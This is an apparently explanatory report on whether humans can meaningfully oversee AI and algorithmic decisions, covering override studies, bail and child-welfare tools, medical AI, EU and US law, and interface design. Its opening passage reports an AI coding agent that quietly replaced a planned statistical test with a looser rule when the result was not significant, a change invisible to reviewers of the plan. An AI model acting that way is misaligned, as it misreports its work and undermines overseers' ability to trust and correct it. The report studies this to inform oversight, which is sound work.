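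To save time, many professionals checked the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. That assumption can be wrong. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes tests in which researchers told agents to look for defensible results that supported a hypothesis. In one run, the test required by the agent's plan gave a result that wasn't statistically significant, so the agent used a looser rule instead. Anyone who read only the plan would have missed the change.

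Developers also relied on automated tests, which check whether code produces the expected results. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and let AI rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. This would give people real control at a higher level, but only over what the tests cover. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

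Another shortcut was to skim summaries, diagrams or function names for anything that looked wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work agents produce, not as laziness. Skimming may reveal that a component is missing, but it is less likely to reveal a subtle mistake in a component that is present.

Developers were most willing to trust agents in areas they knew least about. Some gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the answers agreed, though agreement is weak evidence if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". The developer had the time and authority to reject the code but did not know Go well enough to judge it.

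## Should people be able to overrule a system that is usually right?

A veto lets a person correct a system's mistakes, but also replace its good decisions with bad ones. The developer who approved code in an unfamiliar language could just as easily have rejected code that worked. If someone's overrides introduce more errors than they remove, the people affected would be better off without her veto.

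### Evidence that overrides make decisions worse

The broadest evidence comes from experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In almost all of them, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually call small.

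The result depended heavily on whether people or AI did better alone. When AI did better, giving a person the final say lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with AI alone. When people did better, adding AI improved on their performance by 0.46. In one experiment, AI alone spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, letting people overrule AI will do more harm as AI overtakes them at more tasks.

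Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors the agents made.

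Evidence from real workplaces also counts against overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers but let managers overrule it. An early version of the paper reports that new workers stayed about 15% longer because of the test. Among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner on average. If these managers had mostly been acting on something useful they noticed about an applicant, their hires should have stayed longer. But length of stay is only one sign of a good hire, and a manager may also care how someone treats customers.

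### Judges who would do better to flip a coin

American bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime, and recommends release or detention. Judges can override the recommendation.

Comparing the accuracy of judges and the algorithm is hard because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. But chance largely determined which judge heard each case, and lenient judges released many defendants whom strict judges would have detained. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge would not look less accurate just for wanting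 to release more people.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, which the algorithm did not take into account. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

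A court could let only the best judges override the algorithm, but it would need a lot of data to identify them, and their advantage might disappear with a better algorithm. Teaching other judges what the best ones look for, which Angelova and colleagues also suggest, might work better.

### AI that beats doctors

The gap between AI and people can be much larger in medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study of MAI-DxO, a system that asks for information about a patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right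 and physicians got 47%.

These were simulated cases, and the physicians worked alone instead of in specialist teams. The scores also don't show how a physician with a veto would do, because she might recognise a correct diagnosis that she couldn't have reached herself. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real patients' cases from a Boston emergency department.

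### Monitors who miss the largest errors

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found that people who could change recommendations did not catch the worst errors. Supporters of a veto might have accepted some needless overrides if they had. In the study, 292 people in Switzerland used short profiles of American high school students to predict how the students had ranked in a maths test. Participants could get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the recommendation as it stood, while others could change it.

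Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its recommendations, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change them. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They changed 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest, and they made smaller changes when the error was large. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, published on Oxford Law Blogs, concludes that the participants monitoring the model failed to act as an emergency brake.

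A veto might therefore be useful mainly because it makes people more willing to use a system that is better than they are. This experiment had no such benefit because the human recommendations were as good as the system's.

The participants also had no realistic way to spot the largest errors. They saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, so they couldn't tell when a student with an impressive profile had done badly. The experiment is a fair test of reviewers who have only the same information as the system, but not of reviewers who have evidence of their own.

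### Child welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have their own evidence. They answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used government records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. The tool labelled the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, though screeners could still decline one if a supervisor agreed.

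The tool had a fault that replaced some of the information about families with zeros, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been. Screeners chose to investigate 66% of the calls the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled wrongly.

They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. After investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

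De-Arteaga and colleagues think this worked partly because screeners had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were still correct. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and nobody knows whether newer staff would do as well. The tool gave no explanation of its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged screeners from checking the records.

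The study shows that people can partly make up for a faulty tool, but not that they improve on a working one, since the screeners also overrode correct scores and may have been wrong to do so. Extra information alone isn't enough, because the bail judges had it too and most used it badly. A veto seems most likely to improve accuracy when the reviewer has relevant facts that the system lacks and knows how much weight to give them.

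### How accuracy differs from control

All these studies measure accuracy, or how often decisions are right by some agreed standard, while control depends on whose judgment determines the outcome. A judge who overrides an algorithm at random has a lot of control over who goes to jail, even though she uses it badly. A county that let an excellent tool choose which families to investigate might make very accurate decisions without anyone controlling individual cases.

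Evidence that overrides reduce accuracy is a strong argument against giving people a veto solely to improve accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that organisations may have legal, ethical or safety reasons not to fully automate a decision, even when AI would perform better. Some of those reasons would remain even if the AI improved further.

### Aims with no correct answer

Angelova and colleagues could rank the judges because the law specifies what judges should predict, but it does not specify exactly how many defendants to release. Choosing that number requires what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call judgment. An algorithm might estimate that 30 of the next 100 people a court could detain would otherwise miss court or commit a crime, but that estimate would not establish whether preventing this justifies jailing the other 70.

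This is a good reason for people to control the release rate, but a weak one for letting each judge override individual recommendations. If each judge applied their own release rate, two defendants with the same risk could be treated differently depending on who heard their case. A legislature or a senior court could set one rate for everyone and change it openly.

Sometimes the aims differ from case to case. A cancer patient may prefer a few comfortable months to a longer life with harsh treatment, and she can't make that choice from a prognosis alone, however accurate it is. She should hold the veto, not her doctor. Technical work can also contain value judgments that are easy to miss, as it did when analysts let an agent choose how to measure farm productivity. People have to notice such a choice before they can veto it.

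### One error repeated in every case

Two ways of handling claims can be equally accurate on average but fail very differently. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims, and 200 of them depend on a clause about emergency surgery. If 100 officers share the claims equally and one of them misreads the clause, about two customers will get a wrong refusal. If software misreads it, all 200 will, though the software could still decide 98% of claims correctly.

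People can share errors too. Many of the less accurate judges overreacted to the same kind of alarming case, and officers who attend the same training may all misread the same clause. Still, a large group of people is less likely than one program to make the same mistake every time.

The fault in Allegheny County was an error of this kind. Screeners corrected many of its effects but apparently did not realise that the tool was broken, so it went on producing wrong scores. To stop repeated errors, someone needs to compare overrides across many cases and have the power to suspend the system. Individual overrides can give that person evidence, but only if reviewers can see what the system got wrong. Those in Sele and Chugunova's experiment would have been misleading evidence, because participants were slightly less likely to override the system's worst errors.

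### Answering to the people affected

Someone who loses her freedom or her insurance payment may want to put her case to a person who can explain the decision and change it. Sele and Chugunova's participants rated how often a human should monitor important algorithmic decisions, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The average was 75, even though monitoring had made their own predictions worse. They may not have known that monitoring had this effect, or may have thought human oversight was worth making worse predictions.

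Making decision-makers answer to the public does not necessarily improve how they use a veto. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the election, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The economist Alex Albright found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, judges made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more often in borderline cases. One explanation is that the recommendation protected them from blame if a release went wrong, in which case a judge with a veto may be accountable only in name.

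Accountability requires someone who can reopen a decision, but that person doesn't have to approve every decision in advance. An appeals officer reviews only cases in which somebody objects, and the person objecting often brings facts the system lacked. That gives the officer the kind of advantage the Allegheny screeners had. But appeals can't replace other checks, because many people with good cases never appeal.

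### Being able to change course

A system that is right today may be wrong after a change in the law, a new medical treatment or a shift in what the public considers fair. People then need to be able to alter or replace it. A veto over individual cases doesn't give them this power. A claims officer might be able to overrule any of the software's refusals but have no way to get the software changed.

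The power to switch a system off is also of little use if nobody can do the work without it. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, share Bainbridge's worry that automating routine cases erodes the skill people need for the hard ones. A doctor who only approves an AI's diagnoses might lose that skill too, so keeping her veto would not solve the problem.

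Organisations could instead leave some cases entirely to people. Suppose, as before, that the claims software is right 98% of the time and officers working alone 85% of the time. If officers decided 5% of claims without it, overall accuracy would be:

(0.95 × 0.98) + (0.05 × 0.85) = 0.9735

That is 6.5 more errors per 1,000 claims. An insurer might accept these errors to keep its staff competent, and could correct some of them on appeal. A hospital would find it harder to justify less accurate diagnoses to the patients who received them.

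### Medical AI without a doctor checking it

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II thinks medicine relies too heavily on doctors to catch AI's mistakes. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he argues that most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate AI. In the short term, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the long term, he wants developers to design medical AI that works safely without constant supervision by clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration would test how such systems perform with minimal oversight, and experts would later check random samples of the systems' work.

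There are good arguments for this proposal. If a regulator assumes that a doctor will catch a system's errors, it may approve a system that is unsafe when the doctor is rushed. Testing the system without the doctor would show how safe it is on its own. Patients in places with few specialists could also get expertise they would otherwise lack.

Toma and Yusupov argue that AI can fail on patients who are rare in its training data. They cite models for reading wrist X-rays that performed very badly on children, whose growing bones look different from adults'. They also object that a model trained on a population cannot provide the certainty needed to diagnose an individual. This argument is weaker and doesn't justify a veto on its own, because doctors can't provide certainty either.

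Random checks could easily miss a failure like that. Suppose a system misdiagnoses 2% of patients overall, but 30% of those in a group that makes up one patient in 200. A random sample of 1,000 patients would contain about 20 errors, and only one or two would come from that group, too few to stand out. Auditors could check more patients from groups the system might handle badly, but they would first have to suspect those groups. A doctor treating a child could notice that the diagnosis makes no sense even if she wasn't looking for errors, as long as she still examines the child herself.

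## Can law make human review more than a signature?

If lawmakers want a person to stay involved in a decision, they have to define involvement so that clicking "approve" isn't enough. If a law restricts only the decisions that software makes alone, an insurer can avoid it by paying someone to approve every refusal. Green (2022) warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such laws may even encourage rubber-stamping, because adding a person exempts the decision.

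The best-known law of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

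European regulators noticed the loophole early, and their guidance says that oversight must be more than "just a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But courts have to apply this standard to real workplaces, and in the Uber case two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers.

### When a score counts as the decision

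In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, closed part of the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case began with a woman in Germany who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

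The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's description of lending, where a poor score almost always led to a refusal (Verfassungsblog, 2023). They also worried that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender usually couldn't explain it, according to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* says applies even if the person never invokes it.

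This brings the law closer to recognizing who has real authority, because the judgment depends on how much the score influences the outcome. If an insurer bought coverage scores from a vendor and its officers refused nearly every claim with a low score, a court might treat the score as the decision, even though an officer signed each refusal.

But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether officers read the files. Green notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often, which could tempt a company to set a quota for overrides.

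An override quota could do a lot of harm. In the earlier example, the software is right 98% of the time, and the officer is right in only about 10% of their disagreements. If her employer told her to override the software on 50 of every 1,000 files, and she picked them at random from those disagreements, she would correct about 5 errors and add about 45. Accuracy would fall from 98% to 94%, while her override rate would look more like evidence of independent judgment.

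### What counts as meaningful involvement

Lawmakers and regulators have tried to describe the reviewer's work in newer rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the California Privacy Protection Agency has written rules for businesses that use software to make important decisions about people. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also proposes a definition, but it is a technical paper and does not interpret the law.

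| Source | What makes human involvement count | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Act | It is "meaningful", taking into account how far the decision relies on profiling | In force since February 2026 |
| California rules | The reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
| EDPS | The person actively improves the quality of the system's decisions | Advice only |

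Regulators and courts will mostly have to decide what the British definition requires, although ministers can make further rules about particular kinds of involvement. The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so companies can now automate most important decisions if they inform people and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, and would probably cover a refusal based on a surgeon's letter.

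California's definition is easier to check. An inspector could look at a reviewer's training, the files she opened and whether the software let her change the result. The definition doesn't specify how long she must spend, so a company might argue that a brief look counts as analysis. Both laws impose fewer duties on a company with adequate human involvement, which gives companies a reason to overstate what their reviewers do.

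The EDPS looks at the results of review instead. A company would need to know which decisions were right and whether its reviewers had improved them. This test would expose a reviewer who meets every formal condition but changes nothing. But it measures accuracy more than control, so the bail judges whose overrides increased misconduct would fail it despite their real authority.

### The AI Act's duties, and when they start

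*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five things an overseer must be able to do: understand the system's limits and watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. An organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them in the role.

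Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but awareness of automation bias may not help much. In the experiment with cell samples, a warning about AI errors made little difference at first. A company might put a similar warning in its manual and claim to have followed the Act without changing what overseers do.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that the software has an override button and that the overseer attended a course, but only an experiment could show whether she uses the button in the right cases. Regulators with small budgets may settle for the checklist.

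Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare passers-by with a list of faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or deportation.

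Proving that two people really checked the match may also be hard. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says it could be enough for the system to record both confirmations automatically. A log like that would show two clicks, but not whether the second person had looked at the faces or copied the first person's answer.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start in August 2028.

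Even then, the claims officer may not benefit. The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but doesn't mention claims, so software that drafts refusals could fall outside it.

### A human must dismiss the driver

The Platform Work Directive (EU, 2024) covers software that takes or supports decisions about people who work through apps, so a company can't avoid the rules by saying its software only supports decisions. The company must tell workers which factors the software uses and how much each one matters. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being".

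The directive also addresses reviewers' fear of being punished by their employer. Staff who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. Companies must employ enough of these staff and, at least every two years, evaluate the software's effects with workers' representatives involved. If they find that it has violated workers' rights, they must prevent further violations, if necessary by changing or abandoning the software.

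A worker can discuss a decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the company must reply to that request in writing within two weeks. If the company suspends a worker, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. Fines for breaking the rules on algorithmic management can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

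The directive protects staff who oversee and evaluate the software, but it does not expressly extend those protections to the person who decides a suspension. A company could assign suspensions to someone with little time or independence and still claim that a human had decided. A court could read the provisions together and reject that argument, but only if someone brought a case.

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in a Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive.

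*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three the day before the deadline, leaving out Lithuania. It also found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The Czech government expects its main provisions to start on 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

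The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a driver generally cannot enforce it against a private company until his country passes a law. The EU's court can fine governments that are late, and Simet and Bacciarelli point out that in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers. Drivers can still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly. The Dutch authority used it to fine Uber, but according to CNIL, the decisions in that case involved no human. They were therefore easier to challenge than decisions that somebody signs.

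### American rules on refusing care and managing workers

Several American states now regulate how insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. They use different wording:

- California's rule, in force since January 2025, says that software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide after considering the patient's history and circumstances.
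- Texas has barred software from making such refusals "wholly or partly" since September 2025.
- Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually since July 2026. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

A doctor who spends about a second on each file would struggle to satisfy California's or Arizona's rule, because both describe what a review must involve. The Texas rule goes further than a ban on solely automated refusals, but an insurer could still argue that software played no part in a refusal if it only set the date on which a doctor reviewed the patient, as in the dispute over nH Predict. Federal law also limits the reach of these state laws. It generally shields health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance rules, and it overrides much state regulation of private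 Medicare plans.

An advantage of these laws, and of the Platform Work Directive's rule on suspensions, is that they require a human only for decisions against the patient or worker. Suppose the claims officer receives 240 files a day but has time to check only 24. If the software may pay claims by itself and proposes to refuse one in ten, she has 24 refusals to review and can read them all. This works only if the insurer doesn't then send her ten times as many files, and it doesn't catch claims the software wrongly pays.

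Some employment rules hold employers responsible for the results of automated decisions, even when a manager has approved them. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring or dismissal. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, also apply discrimination law to automated decisions about workers. But these rules offer little help to a worker whose dismissal was mistaken but not discriminatory.

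### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green doubts that better definitions would solve the problem. He collected 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other official documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that all three approaches rely on people to oversee algorithms, which research suggests they do badly.

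Green finds three recurring requirements in the documents that call for meaningful involvement. A reviewer should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. He replies that many reviewers can already override algorithms, but usually make decisions worse when they do. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Even people who don't simply follow a risk score tend to give risk more weight after seeing the score, often without realising.

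Green also argues that human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, since the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use it if it cannot change any.

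A requirement for oversight can also shift blame away from the people who chose the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the officers' investigation, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they hadn't decided to buy the system.

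The EDPS shares many of these doubts and lists six common assumptions that it considers false:

- Systems will operate only in the conditions their designers expected.
- They will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Automation does not affect human judgment.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises it.
- Reviewers have the authority to disagree.
- People and machines work better together than apart.

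Human supervision of an automated system may not be enough to make its decisions human. In 2017, police in Durham, Britain, began using a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says they frequently followed the program. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to provide matching safeguards. This would make it harder for a company to use a signature as proof that a person was in control.

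Human reviewers need the authority to change how an algorithm is used. In 2020, Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and more training or a clearer explanation would not have given it that power.

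### Making institutions prove that oversight works

Green wants the institution to justify an algorithm before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, because he thinks they violate basic rights however accurate they are. For the rest, the institution would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions mostly or entirely alone. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless research showed that it helped them.

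Green would also require an agency that planned to combine the two to show that people could oversee the algorithm. He suggests testing this with ordinary people in a laboratory, then with professionals, and monitoring it after adoption. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He bases this on rules like those of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

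This proposal puts responsibility on people with the power to reject the system, but collecting the evidence would be hard. If claims software is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 ordinary files contain about 20 errors. If an insurer's officers caught 10 of them, the insurer could conclude only that its officers catch between about 27% and 73% of errors. It would also have to pay experts to reread all 1,000 files to find the errors. A small agency might not be able to afford this, and laboratory results may not hold in a busy office.

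Critics could also object that Green holds algorithms to a higher standard than the people they replace. Nobody required the bail judges to prove that their decisions were better than chance. If an agency spends three years testing a tool that would have improved its decisions, defendants are subject to worse decisions during those years. Green answers that rejecting an algorithm does not mean accepting the status quo, because governments can improve decisions in other ways. That is true, but governments may not make those improvements while the tests continue.

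Public approval could become a formality as well. Councillors know much less than the agency that sends them a long technical report, so, like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, they may approve whatever they are sent. Independent tests would give them a better basis for refusing. A private insurer has no voters to consult, so a regulator would have to take the council's place.

Green accepts that better design might improve human oversight, and names one promising method, which is to have reviewers make their own judgment before they see the algorithm's output. He doubts that better design could remove the irony Bainbridge described, that people are asked to check systems that outperform them. His argument is strongest where the reviewer sees only the information the algorithm used. The Allegheny screeners, whom he mentions as an exception, had evidence that the algorithm lacked.

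Lawmakers could define human review so that a reviewer must hear from the driver, patient or customer before confirming a decision against them. Uber's reviewers apparently did not do this. A company might turn the conversation into another formality, but a record of what the person said, and of what the reviewer did to check it, would give a court much more to examine than a click.

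## Which designs keep people in control?

A rule that the claims officer must hear from the customer helps only if she has time to listen and has not already made up her mind. Laws leave most of these details to the people who build the software and the organisations that use it. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty steps these groups could take, from making users think before they see an answer to scheduling breaks. A few are the researchers' own untested ideas, and the rest come from research in psychology and on how people use computers.

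A design can also support one kind of oversight without supporting another. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is for people to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, the second is for them to catch its errors, and the third is for them to make better decisions with the system than either could alone. A stop button helps with the first aim, but it doesn't help an officer who can't tell that a refusal is wrong.

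### Judging first

An officer who reads the software's draft before the case file tends to start from the draft and adjust, which psychologists call anchoring. In a judging-first design, the software hides its draft until she has recorded her own decision. This is meant to limit the draft's influence on her, but it gives her no new information about the case.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, to cut carbohydrates while keeping a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. Some people had to choose before they saw the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but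 they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking.

Later results are less encouraging. In the heart sound experiment, judging first did not help people cope with a failing AI. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI. Those who first recorded a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

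Judging first may therefore give the reviewer more control without making her more accurate. In the earlier example, the software is right in about 90% of its disagreements with the officer. If judging first made her keep her own answer in 30 more of those disagreements, she would on average correct 3 of the software's errors and add 27 of her own. A hospital whose doctors are better than its AI would make fewer errors with the same change.

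The main drawback is time, because the officer has to do the whole job on every file. An insurer could reduce the extra work by having her judge first on only a random sample. Mitchell and colleagues point out that her recorded answers can also be analyzed later. For example, if she disagreed with the software twice as often after a month, someone could find out why. But she has to work from the original documents, because if she relies on the software's summary, she can't see what it leaves out, even when she judges first.

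### Explanations can increase deference

Explanations should help a reviewer to spot bad reasoning. But a well-written explanation can also persuade her to accept a bad recommendation.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 early-stage innovations should pass a first screening. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the innovations came from an innovation challenge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and four human experts provided the benchmark for a correct decision.

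Evaluators relied on the AI more when it gave reasons, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that they were also more inclined to follow a wrong recommendation when it came with reasons. Both groups with AI still did better than evaluators working alone. Lane and colleagues warn that the reasons may have led people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

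"Correct" here meant agreeing with four experts, and nobody yet knows which of the innovations will succeed. The evaluators also had many entries to review, so someone with an hour for each might use the reasons better. But expertise may not be enough. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier experiment, found that AI-written reasons influenced subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

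A language model can argue fluently for either paying or refusing the same claim, so the officer learns little from the fluency of its argument. A reason she can check, such as a quotation from the policy with a link to the page, is more useful.

The software could also give the best case for each answer, which the agent in the farming trial rarely did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering several options instead of one to accept or reject, and asking users at important moments what evidence would change their minds. Both take longer to read and answer, and a reviewer who gets the same question 50 times a day may start pasting in the same reply. Some people won't look at explanations at all, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* discusses Alex Chan's research on why.

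An AI system's explanations could get worse if developers train it on users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues describe how tired users could approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, developers could count each approval as a success, and training could then produce more such summaries. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. Developers could reduce it by training only on decisions that someone has audited.

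### Evidence from outside the system

The Allegheny screeners had evidence that did not come from the faulty tool. A claims office could give its officers similar evidence by showing them the surgeon's letter beside the summary, or by having them phone the customer before they confirm a refusal. Either step could supply information missing from the summary, which officers would not get by judging the case first or by reading a better explanation.

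If the officer has 24 refusals a day and spends ten minutes on each call, she will be on the phone for four hours a day. The insurer could save time by requiring calls only for large claims or those where the software reports low confidence, but the software may report high confidence precisely because it never received the second letter. Calls about a few randomly chosen claims would show how often that happens.

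The equivalent for an AI agent is to check its summary of its work against the raw log of its actions, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Software can do much of the comparison.

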